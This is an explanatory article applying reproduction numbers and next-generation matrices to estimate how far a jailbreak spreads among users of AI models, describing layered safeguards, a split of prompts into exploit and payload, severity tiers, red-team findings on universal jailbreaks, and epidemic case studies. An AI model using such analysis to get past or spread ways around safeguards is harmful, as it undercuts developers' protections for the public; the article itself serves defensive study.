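# Using next-generation matrix reproduction numbers to estimate how far one jailbreak spreads among users of an AI model

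## What is a jailbreak, and why compare its spread to an epidemic?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer takes to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, weapons and other harmful work. Users can write down a jailbreak for others to copy, so we can ask, as epidemiologists do about infections, whether it will spread through the population or die out once one person has it.

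Epidemiologists measure how far a disease spreads with the reproduction number (R), the average number of new cases that one typical case causes. When a population contains different groups of people, they calculate R from a next-generation matrix, a table showing how many new cases a case in one group causes, on average, in each group. Whether these methods apply to jailbreaks depends first on what a jailbreak has to get past and what one user copies from another.

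### The safeguards on a deployed model

Developers layer their safeguards, an approach usually called defence in depth. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of a review of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they combine measures at training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage.

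Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the company's model Claude Fable 5, gives an example of each layer. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check each exchange as it happens and block the response if the request or the answer looks harmful. Monitoring is slower. The company reviews past use for patterns of misuse, and a developer that finds some can close the account. Anthropic's follow-up post also lists access controls, which limit who may use a model. For example, Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners.

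Classifiers have to use little compute, because they check every exchange, and they have to be right nearly all the time, because each false alarm turns away somebody with an innocent question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic dealt with both problems. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which alone decides whether to refuse. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to this second check. On real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

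For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms by setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It called this over-blocking a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a user who gets a request just past the boundary usually obtains something that was not dangerous anyway.

A jailbreak has to get past the model's trained refusals and the classifiers in the same exchange. It does not prevent monitoring, so a user may get an answer today and lose the account next week. It also does not change the model. The next user faces the same safeguards and needs their own copy of the technique, so the technique spreads among people, and the model is more like the place where they use it than like a patient.

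None of these layers is perfect. In a June 2026 statement, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues had paid testers attack their systems, and in more than 1,700 hours of work on the final one, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. But experts working outside the payment scheme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, using a great deal of effort and some automated tools.

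### What one user can copy from another

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful question or instruction that the user wants the model to act on. Some exploits work only with the payload their author built them for, so they are of little use to anyone who wants something else. Others work with almost any payload, so a user can swap in a new request and pass the exploit on to a stranger with entirely different purposes.

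Jailbreaks are therefore worth copying because they can be reused. Piet and colleagues expected jailbreaks to follow a diffusion process, in which someone discovers one, people share and promote it on social platforms, and use at scale comes later. They said a realistic dataset should reflect this process, but they assumed it and did not measure it. The assumption is reasonable, and an epidemic starts in roughly the same way.

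How much a jailbreak unblocks varies a lot. In its June 2026 post Anthropic sorted jailbreaks by how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, and no further.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

The post grew out of a real case. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, found that several less capable ones could do the same, and classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to then as minor. (Anthropic was grading jailbreaks of its own product here. The US government, on learning of the Amazon report, had put export controls on the model, and lifted them on June 30.)

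There is no single agreed cut-off for calling a jailbreak "universal". Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one domain, such as biological weapons. In the testing behind *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak counted as universal if its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that the model answers when a user applies the jailbreak, was above 75% in at least one domain. A jailbreak that consistently works on 60% of the questions in a domain would meet only the first definition. Anyone counting cases of "a universal jailbreak" therefore has to choose a definition first.

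By that 75% standard, the testers found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. So in August 2026, as far as the testers could tell, some models had no universal jailbreak that could spread among users. That may not last, since Anthropic thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

Anthropic's published draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks already includes a score for discoverability, one of its four parts, which grades how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential gets zero. The score describes a single moment and rises as people pass the technique on. The scale doesn't measure how many others each person passes it to, which a reproduction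 number would.

A jailbreak could spread through a very large population. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That is an upper limit on how many of the company's users could pick up a jailbreak, but a poor estimate of how many would, because almost none of them are looking for one. Still, if only one user in a million wanted one (an invented fraction, for scale), that would be 1,200 people.

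### How an infection grows or dies out

The simplest epidemic model divides a population into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the infection. Infected people have it and can pass it on. Recovered people have had it and cannot catch it again. People move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and the rates at which they do so determine the course of the epidemic.

Suppose each person with an infection meets four people a day, stays infectious for five days and infects one in ten of the susceptible people they meet. At the start, when everyone else is susceptible, the first infected person meets twenty people and infects two. Those two infect four, the four infect eight, and the tenth round, or generation, of infections has about 1,000 cases. The average number of people one case infects when everyone else is still susceptible is called the basic reproduction number, R0, and here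 it is 2. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) explained that modellers often calculate R0 from the three quantities used in this example: the rate of contact, the chance of infection per contact and the length of time a person stays infectious.

This doubling cannot continue indefinitely. Thirty doublings would turn one case into more than a billion, but long before then, infected people start meeting people who have already recovered. Once half the population has recovered, only ten of the twenty people our infected person meets are susceptible, and one of them catches the infection. Epidemiologists call the average number of people each case infects at a given time the effective reproduction number. In the simple model, it equals R0 multiplied by the share of people still susceptible. The table starts from 100 current cases with R0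 = 2 and, for simplicity, holds the susceptible share fixed for three generations.

| Share still susceptible | Effective R | Cases in the third generation after 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 800 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 338 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 51 |

The threshold is R = 1, where each case exactly replaces itself. Each generation is larger than the last if R is above 1 and smaller if R is below 1. These changes compound, so even a small difference from 1 has a large effect over many generations. After twenty generations, 100 cases become about 670 at R = 1.1 and about 12 at R = 0.9.

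This is also where the idea of herd immunity comes from. If enough people are immune, the effective number drops below 1 and the infection dwindles, even though many people could still catch it. In the simple model, the required share is 1 − 1/R0, which is half the population when R0 is 2. Vaccination lowers the effective number this way but doesn't change R0, which by definition describes a population in which everyone is susceptible. Delamater and colleagues listed confusing the two numbers among the common mistakes.

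Whether a reproduction number is above or below 1 doesn't determine how many people are eventually infected. With R0 = 2 and no intervention, about 80% of the population catches the infection in the end. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a standard formula, P = 1 − e^(−R0·P), where P is the share of people who are ever infected. The number of current infections starts to fall once half the population has been infected, but many people are still infected at that point and continue to infect others. An infection with R = 0.8 will certainly die out, but a single case still leads to five cases on average, counting itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). At R = 0.95, the average is twenty.

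Chance also matters, mostly at the beginning. R is an average, so the first infected person may infect nobody. Vegvari and colleagues pointed out that an outbreak from one case can die out within a few generations even when R0 is above 1.

R0 also doesn't measure how fast something spreads. It is the number of new cases each case causes, so an R0 of 2 is compatible with cases doubling every day or every year. Nor does it measure how much harm each case does. Delamater and colleagues stressed both points, and added that R0 depends on how people live and whom they meet as well as on the pathogen. For measles, one of the most studied infections, they cited a 2017 review that found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3. If R0 can vary that much for one virus, nobody should expect a jailbreak to have a single R0. Any figure would describe the jailbreak among a certain set of users, in the places where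 they talk, over a certain period.

### The same question about a jailbreak

In the comparison with an epidemic, a user who has a working copy of the jailbreak (a holder) corresponds to an infected person. Users who could pick it up and would use it are susceptible. A holder stops counting as a case when the jailbreak stops working for them, for instance because the developer has issued a patch (any change that blocks the jailbreak). R0 would be the average number of new holders that one typical holder creates while nobody else has the jailbreak yet.

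Parts of the comparison fit badly. A patch can reach every user of a model at the same moment, which no vaccine can do. A person with influenza infects a few people, whereas one forum post can reach thousands, and most people who copy a jailbreak may never share it. Averaging over such different groups can mislead in ordinary epidemiology too. According to *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*, an overall R of 1 can hide the early signs of a resurgence because it averages over groups that behave differently. The next-generation matrix keeps such groups separate, which is why we try it here.

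Nobody appears to have published a reproduction number for a jailbreak passing between human users, and it is not obvious that one exists. Can anyone determine whether a jailbreak's reproduction number is above or below 1, and if so, would that let them predict how far the jailbreak will spread?

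## How does the next-generation matrix produce a threshold?

When cases are similar, the reproduction number is a simple average of how many new cases each one causes. If groups differ, the average depends on how much weight each group gets, and the obvious choices can give a number below 1 for an infection that will grow, or above 1 for one that will die out. The next-generation matrix derives the weights from how the infection spreads within and between groups.

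### Why a plain average fails

Malaria passes from people to mosquitoes and back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person infects ten mosquitoes and each infected mosquito infects 0.05 people. The ten mosquitoes then infect half a person between them, so the number of infected people halves on every round trip and the infection dies out. Averaging 10 and 0.05 gives about 5, which would wrongly suggest a fast-growing epidemic.

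Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, discussed a case of this kind. They rejected using the larger of the two numbers because the other number applies to the next generation. Two generations multiply the cases by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the average growth factor per generation is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, which is below 1, as it should be when cases halve every two generations.

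A plain average can also underestimate spread. Take a sexually transmitted infection that lasts a year, in a population where 90% of people have one partner a year and 10% have eleven. The average is two partners. If the infection passes to a partner with probability 0.2, using that average gives 0.4 new cases per case, so the infection should disappear. But people with eleven partners are also eleven times as likely to catch it as people with one. They make up 55% of new cases, so a new case has 6.5 partners on average and infects 1.3 people. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (Van den Driessche, 2017) gives the general rule for this kind of mixing, in which the relevant number of contacts is the mean plus the ratio of the variance to the mean, here 2 + 9/2 = 6.5.

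So the weights should be each group's share of the cases, and that share depends on who infects whom.

### The matrix and its dominant eigenvalue

The next-generation matrix, K, has a row and a column for each type of case. The entry in row i, column j is the expected number of new type-i cases that one type-j case causes over the whole course of its infection, while everyone else is still susceptible. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction for new modellers, uses this example:

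| | Caused by one adult case | Caused by one child case |
|---|---|---|
| New adult cases | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| New child cases | 0.14 | 1.72 |

An adult causes 1.72 new cases in total and a child causes 2.56. R0 differs from both numbers and from their average, 2.14. We can find R0 by starting with one case of each type and applying the matrix repeatedly. The first generation has 1.58 + 0.84 = 2.42 adult cases and 0.14 + 1.72 = 1.86 child cases. Applying the matrix to those cases gives the second generation.

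| Generation | Adult cases | Child cases | Growth factor | Adults' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | 50% |
| 1 | 2.42 | 1.86 | 2.14 | 57% |
| 2 | 5.39 | 3.54 | 2.09 | 60% |
| 3 | 11.48 | 6.84 | 2.05 | 63% |
| 4 | 23.89 | 13.37 | 2.03 | 64% |

The growth factor approaches 2, and the adults' share approaches two thirds. Once there are two adults for every child, the mix stops changing, because two adults and one child cause four adult cases and two child cases. In linear algebra, a mix that the matrix only scales up or down is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. This is written Kv = λv, where K is the matrix, v is the mix and λ is the factor.

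This matrix has a second eigenvalue, 1.3, with eigenvector (3, −1). This eigenvector cannot describe a real outbreak because it contains a negative number of children, but it accounts for the difference between the starting mix and the settled one. One adult and one child equal 0.8 × (2, 1) minus 0.2 × (3, −1). The first part doubles every generation and the second grows only 1.3-fold, so the second shrinks by about a third relative to the first each time. After a few generations it contributes little to the total. A different starting mix would change the 0.8 and the 0.2, but the growth factor would still settle at 2.

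This is why Diekmann and colleagues, in the 1990 paper, defined R0 as the dominant eigenvalue of K, the one largest in absolute value. This definition also makes precise the "typical" case in the usual definition of R0, which is a case drawn at random from the settled mix. In Brouwer's example, that case is an adult with probability 2/3 and a child with probability 1/3, so it causes on average (2/3 × 1.72) + (1/3 × 2.56) = 2 new cases.

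For a matrix with two types there is an exact formula. If the trace is the sum of the two diagonal entries (1.58 + 1.72 = 3.3), and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two (2.6), then

R0 = ½ × (trace + √(trace² − 4 × determinant)) = ½ × (3.3 + √0.49) = 2.

Cases of one type can each cause more than one new case without leading to an outbreak. In another of Brouwer's matrices, a type 1 case causes 0.7 new type 1 cases and no type 2 cases, while a type 2 case causes 0.4 new type 1 cases and 0.8 new type 2 cases. Each type 2 case therefore causes 1.2 new cases in total, but R0 is only 0.8, because each type 2 case causes fewer than one new type 2 case and the type 1 cases it causes die out even faster.

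In that matrix, no chain of infection leads from type 1 back to type 2. If we change the 0.8 to 1.2, R0 becomes 1.2, and an infection that arrives in a type 2 person can take off, but one that arrives in a type 1 person still fades away. The 1990 paper's conclusion that any introduction starts an epidemic when R0 is above 1 therefore requires irreducibility, which means that each type can lead to every other type, directly or through intermediate cases.

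### Building the matrix from a model

Researchers can rarely observe the entries of K directly. More often they have a compartmental model, a set of equations for how individuals move between states such as susceptible, infectious and recovered. *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2010) gives a procedure for deriving K from such a model.

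Their first example has two latent categories. A latent individual carries the infection but cannot yet pass it on. A share p of new cases enter the latent state E₁ and the rest enter E₂, and the two groups become infectious at different rates, ν₁ and ν₂. Infectious individuals (I) infect others at rate β and recover at rate γ. Everyone dies at rate μ, whatever their state. With S for the number of susceptible individuals and N for the whole population, the equations for the infected states are:

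- dE₁/dt = pβSI/N − (ν₁ + μ)E₁
- dE₂/dt = (1 − p)βSI/N − (ν₂ + μ)E₂
- dI/dt = ν₁E₁ + ν₂E₂ − (γ + μ)I

The paper leaves the rates as symbols, so the values here are illustrative. An animal lives ten months on average, so the death rate μ is 0.1 per month. A quarter of new cases are fast (p = 0.25, ν₁ = 0.9 per month) and the rest are slow (ν₂ = 0.1 per month). An infectious animal infects 1.5 others a month (β) and recovers at a rate of 0.4 per month (γ).

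The first step is to list the infected states, which here are E₁, E₂ and I. Susceptible and recovered animals cannot infect others, so their equations are not needed.

The second step is to linearise the equations around the infection-free state. The term βSI/N is nonlinear because it multiplies two quantities that both change. At the start of an outbreak nearly every animal is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the term becomes βI. Each infected animal then causes new infections at the same rate, β, however many others are infected.

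The third step is to split what remains into transmissions, T, and transitions, Σ. T contains only the creation of new cases. An infectious animal creates E₁ cases at a rate of pβ = 0.375 a month and E₂ cases at a rate of (1 − p)β = 1.125 a month, and every other entry of T is zero. Σ contains everything else that happens to an infected animal, namely becoming infectious, recovering or dying.

The fourth step is to compute −TΣ⁻¹. The inverse looks forbidding, but −Σ⁻¹ has a simple meaning. Its entry in row i, column j is the average time that an individual now in state j will go on to spend in state i. For our animals, in months:

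| | Now in E₁ | Now in E₂ | Now in I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future months in E₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future months in E₂ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Future months in I | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |

The 1.8 is the average number of months that an animal entering E₁ spends infectious. Such an animal has a 90% chance of surviving long enough to become infectious, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Infectious animals stay infectious for 1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2 months on average, and 90% of 2 months is 1.8. Slow cases have a 50% chance of surviving the latent period, so they average 1 infectious month.

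Multiplying by T converts infectious months into new cases. A new E₁ case is infectious for 1.8 months and creates 0.375 new E₁ cases per month, for a total of 0.675.

The last step is to keep only the states that a new case can enter. No animal goes straight from susceptible to infectious, so the row and column for I can go. That leaves K:

| | Caused by one new E₁ case | Caused by one new E₂ case |
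|---|---|---|
| New E₁ cases | 0.675 | 0.375 |
| New E₂ cases | 2.025 | 1.125 |

The general formula for this model is

R0 = [pν₁/(ν₁ + μ) + (1 − p)ν₂/(ν₂ + μ)] × β/(γ + μ).

With our numbers, the bracket is 0.225 + 0.375 = 0.6, the share of new cases that survive to become infectious. The second factor is 3, the number of animals each of those infects, so R0 is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the transmission rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 a month, R0 would be 0.96 and the infection would die out.

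R0 is unusually easy to calculate in this example because 25% of new cases are fast and 75% are slow, whichever type of animal infected them. The proportions therefore stay the same after one generation, and R0 is the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.675 + 1.125 = 1.8. If fast and slow animals also differed in which type they infected, this sum would generally be wrong, and R0 would need the longer two-type formula.

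Diekmann and colleagues recommended skipping the algebra where possible and writing down each entry of K by following one new case from start to finish, as we did with the 0.675. This method suits a jailbreak because there is no established set of equations for one.

Many papers instead write the calculation as FV⁻¹, a form that comes from van den Driessche and Watmough (2002), *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*. Their F is the same as T, and their V is Σ with the signs reversed, so FV⁻¹ is the matrix from the fourth step with the row and column for I still included. In our example it has three rows, and the third is all zeros. The 2010 paper proved that the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so both give 1.8. In either form, the modeller must decide which events count as new infections, and this choice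 can change R0 without changing whether it is above or below 1.

### When two groups keep an infection going together

Suppose that neither of two groups could sustain an infection alone. Write K with rows (a, b) and (c, d). A type 1 case causes a new cases of type 1 and c of type 2, while a type 2 case causes b of type 1 and d of type 2. Both a and d are below 1, so within either group by itself the infection would die out. It can still spread if the groups infect each other enough, and the condition is

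bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

A single type 1 case causes *a* cases in its own group, those cause *a*², and so on. The whole chain, including the first case, contains 1/(1 − *a*) cases. Each of these causes *c* type 2 cases, so the chain starts *c*/(1 − *a*) type 2 chains. Each type 2 chain contains 1/(1 − *d*) cases, and each of those causes *b* type 1 cases. After one full loop, the original case has led to *bc*/((1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)) new type 1 chains. If that number is above 1, every loop starts more chains than the one before. Diekmann and colleagues used similar reasoning in 1990, treating each chain within a group as a "clan" and counting the clans.

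The eigenvalues give the same condition. They are the values of λ for which λ² − (a + d)λ + ad − bc equals zero. At λ = 1 this expression equals (1 − a)(1 − d) − bc. If that value is negative, the curve crosses zero somewhere above 1, so the larger eigenvalue is above 1. If it is zero or positive, neither eigenvalue exceeds 1, because a + d is less than 2, which puts the curve's lowest point to the left of 1.

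For a lopsided example, let a = 0.2, b = 9, c = 0.1 and d = 0.5. A type 1 case causes 0.3 new cases on average, and a type 2 case causes 9.5, nearly all of them type 1. A jailbreak could spread this way if a few users post it for many others who seldom pass it on. The infection spreads because bc, which is 0.9, exceeds (1 − a)(1 − d), which is 0.4, and R0 is 1.31. Once the mix has settled, about eight cases in nine are type 1, so most cases cause fewer than one new case on average even though the epidemic is growing.

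The result depends heavily on c, the smallest entry. If c fell from 0.1 to 0.04, bc would be 0.36, R0 would be 0.97 and the infection would die out. The two values would be hard to tell apart using a few dozen type 1 cases, since 50 cases would cause about five type 2 cases if c were 0.1 and about two if it were 0.04.

### How much control one group needs

The herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, also applies to any control that prevents the same share of new cases in every group. Often control measures reach only one group. Spraying against mosquitoes, for example, does nothing directly to the people who have malaria. Mick Roberts and Hans Heesterbeek introduced the type reproduction number in 2003 for this situation. It is the number of new cases of one type that a case of that type causes, counting chains that pass through other types on the way. For type 1 in a two-type matrix, *Structure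 of epidemic models* gives it as

T₁ = a + bc/(1 − d).

The first term counts direct infections within the group. The second counts infections that return to the group by a detour through type 2. A type 1 case causes c cases of type 2, each of those starts a chain of 1/(1 − d) type 2 cases, and every case in the chain causes b cases of type 1. With more than two types, the formula is T₁ = eᵀK[I − (I − P)K]⁻¹e, where e is a column with 1 for the chosen type and 0 for the others, I is the identity matrix, and P is a matrix that keeps the chosen type and removes the rest. The inverse adds up detours of every length.

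The formula holds only if d is below 1. If d is above 1, the infection can sustain itself in type 2 alone, so control aimed only at type 1 will not end it. When d is below 1, T₁ is above 1 exactly when R0 is above 1, and the infection dies out if control prevents more than a fraction 1 − 1/T₁ of new type 1 cases.

Van den Driessche also describes a more general version, the target reproduction number, for measures that affect only certain entries of the matrix. If a measure affects only b, the infections that pass from type 2 to type 1, the target reproduction number works out as bc/((1 − a)(1 − d)), which is the number of new chains per loop. In the lopsided example, the required effort looks like this:

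| New cases that control can prevent | Reproduction number to use | Share it has to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 1.31 | 24% |
| Type 1 only | 2.00 | 50% |
| Type 2 only | 1.63 | 38% |
| Type 1 cases caught from type 2 only | 2.25 | 56% |

Targeting type 2 alone requires preventing 38% of its cases, compared with 24% of all cases when the measure applies to everyone. Because type 2 makes up only about 11% of cases, that 38% is about 4% of all new cases at the outset. This is far fewer than the alternatives require, provided that somebody can tell in advance who belongs to type 2.

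### Why R0 does not fix the speed

K describes spread by generation, but public health officials usually see cases by date. The growth rate r links the two and is defined so that cases grow in proportion to e^(rt) over time t. Diekmann and colleagues gave a full proof in 2010 that r is positive exactly when R0 is above 1, zero when R0 equals 1 and negative when R0 is below 1.

The threshold at R = 1 is easiest to explain with one group. Let β(τ) be the rate at which a case causes new cases at time τ after its own infection. The integral of β(τ) over the whole infection is R. If the epidemic is growing at rate r, the number of new cases a time τ ago was e^(−rτ) times today's number. Those earlier cases caused today's, so the integral of β(τ)e^(−rτ) over all τ must equal 1 (the Euler–Lotka equation). When r = 0, the integral is R. If R is above 1, r must be positive to bring the integral down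 to 1, and if R is below 1, r must be negative to bring it up.

*The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (Bouros, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to interacting groups with different generation intervals, the times between a case and the cases it causes. The dominant eigenvalue replaces the integral. In simulations of three age groups, changing the generation intervals changed the speed of epidemics but not the threshold. Cases in all three groups eventually grew at the same rate, even when one group's average interval was several times as long as another's. When the intervals were long and unequal, case numbers fluctuated at first, so a short run of early data could misrepresent the trend.

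A high R0 need not mean fast growth, because growth also depends on the generation interval. Suppose that infection A has an R0 of 1.5 and always takes two days per generation, while infection B has an R0 of 4 and takes thirty. In thirty days, infection A goes through fifteen generations and one case becomes about 440, while infection B goes through one generation and reaches 4.

The growth rate r depends on the spread of the intervals as well as their average. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula for intervals that follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b (not the a and b in the matrix): r = b(R^(1/a) − 1). If R = 2 and every interval is exactly ten days, cases double every ten days. If the intervals still average ten days but follow an exponential distribution (a = 1, b = 0.1), cases double about every seven days, because the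 cases that arise after short intervals start causing further cases sooner.

The same problem arises in reverse when researchers have measured r and want R. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, illustrated it with HIV in South Africa, where they estimated that r was 0.452 per year early in the epidemic. People can pass on HIV within months of infection or many years later, and the share of early transmission is uncertain. Under their assumptions about timing, R is about 5.7 if 10% of transmission is early, 3.6 if 23% is, and 2.4 if 40% is. They considered a condom programme that cuts transmission by 75%, which would stop the epidemic only if R were below 4. The growth curve shows that R was above 1, but determining whether the programme would have worked also requires knowing the share of early transmission.

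Dushoff and Park called R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed, and argued that modellers had relied too heavily on strength. Either number can show whether an outbreak is growing, and r is often easier to measure. R is more useful for working out what share of transmission an intervention has to prevent.

### What the method assumes

The linearisation assumes that there are few cases and many susceptible people, so K describes the start of an outbreak. Brouwer cautions against replacing the full model with repeated multiplication by K. Once a tenth of every group is immune, each entry of K is about a tenth too high, and the error grows as more people become immune.

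Van den Driessche and Watmough also assumed that rates do not depend on how long an individual has spent in a compartment. Somebody who has been infectious for a month then has the same chance of recovering tomorrow as somebody who became infectious today, which is false for most diseases. This assumption comes from their compartmental method, not from the definition of K. The 1990 definition lets infectiousness rise and fall during an infection, because each entry of K depends only on the total number of new infections expected over its course.

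The second sense, that conditions must not change while a case is still causing new ones, is harder to avoid. If they change, as when a developer patches the model halfway through a jailbreak's spread, the matrix entries describe what would have happened without the change.

The model treats everyone within a type as alike. If a type labelled "adults" contains a few people who infect dozens and many who infect nobody, K contains only their average. This doesn't affect the threshold for the average course of the epidemic as long as the few are no more likely than the rest to catch the infection. If they are more likely to catch it, as in the example with eleven partners, they belong in a separate type, because averaging them with the rest biases R0 downward.

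The threshold assumes that no infections arrive from outside. With R = 0.8 and ten imported cases per generation, the number of cases settles at fifty per generation instead of falling to zero, because fifty cases cause forty in the next generation and imports add ten. An observer who saw a steady fifty cases and didn't know about the imports would conclude that R was 1.

When R0 is below the threshold of 1, an infection that starts with a few cases will die out. But van den Driessche notes that in some models, including some with an imperfect vaccine, an infection that is already common can persist at the same R0. Whether it persists depends on how many people are infected at the start, and eliminating it may require pushing R0 well below 1.

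## Where have reproduction numbers been measured for things other than diseases?

Researchers have estimated R for online dares and applied the same mathematics to news stories and marketing emails. Since early 2026 they have also published values for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users and can pick up instructions or topics from one another. The published values range from about 1 to 32, and some of the highest result mostly from the assumptions used to calculate them.

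### Online fads

In 2014 and 2015, several games spread through social media by nomination. In "neknomination", people filmed themselves downing a drink and typically nominated two or three friends to do the same within 24 hours. *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion* (Kucharski, 2016) estimated R0 for this game and three others in the United Kingdom. In the other three, people posted a selfie without makeup, tipped icy water over themselves, or went back to their first Facebook profile picture.

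Nobody had a list of the players, so Kucharski used the daily volume of Google searches for each game as a proxy. He fitted the model of susceptible, infected and recovered people to this data. In the model, a nominated person became infectious, did the task, nominated others and recovered. The model works with shares of a population, so he could fit it without knowing how many people might have played. That would help with a jailbreak, since nobody knows how many users want one.

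| Game | R0 (95% interval) | Generation interval (days) | Predicted days to peak | UK variation explained | Australian variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neknomination | 1.93 (1.57–2.35) | 2.04 | 13.3 | 70% | 52% |
| No makeup selfie | 2.47 (1.92–3.14) | 1.70 | 8.3 | 89% | 70% |
| Ice bucket challenge | 1.93 (1.63–2.36) | 1.99 | 12.9 | 98% | 68% |
| First profile picture | 2.29 (1.70–3.22) | 0.94 | 4.6 | 94% | 58% |

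The predicted peaks assume that one person in a thousand is infectious at the start. The selfie game has the higher R0, but the profile-picture game peaks first because its generations are only about half as long.

The last column shows the out-of-sample test, in which Kucharski kept the British parameters and compared the simulated outbreaks with Australian searches, which he had not used to fit the model. The model did worst on neknomination. Australia had a second peak at the time of the British outbreak, and Kucharski suggested that players were nominating friends in the other country. The model did not include such imported cases.

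An earlier study of the ice bucket challenge traced chains of nominations that began with 99 celebrities and estimated an R0 of 1.43 (1.23–1.65), compared with 1.93 from the searches. The two generation intervals are close (2.1 and 1.99 days), and Kucharski considered the R0 values similar in magnitude. The difference still matters for control, because stopping the fad would mean preventing 30% of new cases at an R0 of 1.43 and 48% at 1.93.

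The search-based values may be too high, since people also search for fads they have only read about. If each neknomination player named two or three friends, an R0 of 1.93 would require between 64% and 97% of those friends to film themselves drinking, which seems like a lot.

In the fitted model, R fell below 1 within a week or two of each outbreak's start. This can happen in the model only because too few people are left who have not yet played. Boredom would cause a similar fall in searches, as would a patch in the case of a jailbreak, so we can't identify the cause from a falling curve alone.

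All four games were also studied because they were famous. Games that died out left no search curve to fit, so a sample of well-known fads makes high values of R0 look more typical than they are. Kucharski estimated that even with these values of R0, only 48% to 60% of such games would take off from a single player. (His formula, 1 − 1/R0, fits the uneven transmission that his model implies. The Poisson distribution that the paper names would give about 78% to 89%.)

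### News stories on Digg

Digg was a news site whose users voted for stories. A vote made the story visible to the voter's followers, who could then vote for it. *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman, 2011) tracked 3,553 stories that reached the front page in June 2009, across a network of about 280,000 users and 1.7 million follower links.

With data this detailed, every user can be a separate type in the next-generation matrix, K. If each follower of a voter votes with probability q, then K is q times the table of who follows whom, and R0 is q times that table's dominant eigenvalue. Ver Steeg and colleagues calculated that cascades, the trees of people who pass on one item, should take off once q exceeds 0.00587, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 170. In their simulations, cascades did start to take off near that value of q.

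The average user had only about six followers. Among users with exactly one friend who had voted, 1.3% voted too, so the average gives an R0 of 6 × 0.013, or 0.08, and the eigenvalue gives 170 × 0.013, or 2.2. The eigenvalue is much larger than the average because a few users had enormous followings and users within clusters followed one another. When Ver Steeg and colleagues shuffled the links, keeping each user's number of followers but breaking up the clusters, the eigenvalue dropped to about 108.

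Most cascades reached fewer than 0.1% of users, although with an R0 of 2.2 a typical story would be expected to reach much of the site. The cascade that began with a story's submitter averaged 156 voters. Only one story, about Michael Jackson's death, reached a substantial share of active users, about 5%. Standard epidemic models predicted about ten times as many voters as the stories got.

Most of the shortfall came from repeat exposures to the same story. About 63% of the users who saw a story through a friend had more than one friend who had voted for it. In the standard model, each of those friends has a separate chance of infecting the user. A user with ten voting friends would therefore have a 12% chance of voting (1 − 0.987¹⁰), about ten times the rate on Digg, where exposures after the first added almost nothing. When Ver Steeg and colleagues reran the simulation with a single chance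 per user, regardless of how many friends had voted, the cascades were about the same size as those on Digg.

This hardly affects the threshold, because at the start few people have seen the story twice. Later, each new voter has fewer followers who haven't already seen it, and R falls below 1 before the story has reached most of the network. After about 100 votes, the chance that a new follower would vote also began to fall. The paper suggests possible reasons: the story was getting old, newer ones were pushing it out of sight, or users had been voting to get it onto the front page and had now succeeded.

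People who look for jailbreaks probably read some of the same forums, so a similar limit could apply. A second post about a jailbreak would then reach many users who had already seen and ignored it, and counting every view as a new chance of transmission would overestimate its spread. The Digg stories were also a favourable sample, because all of them had been popular enough to reach the front page, yet their cascades stayed small.

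### Broadcasts and chains

A post can reach a thousand people because one account has a thousand readers, or because people pass it on over many steps. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) contrasts a Christmas basketball game that draws millions of views by broadcast alone with a tweet that can reach as many through resharing.

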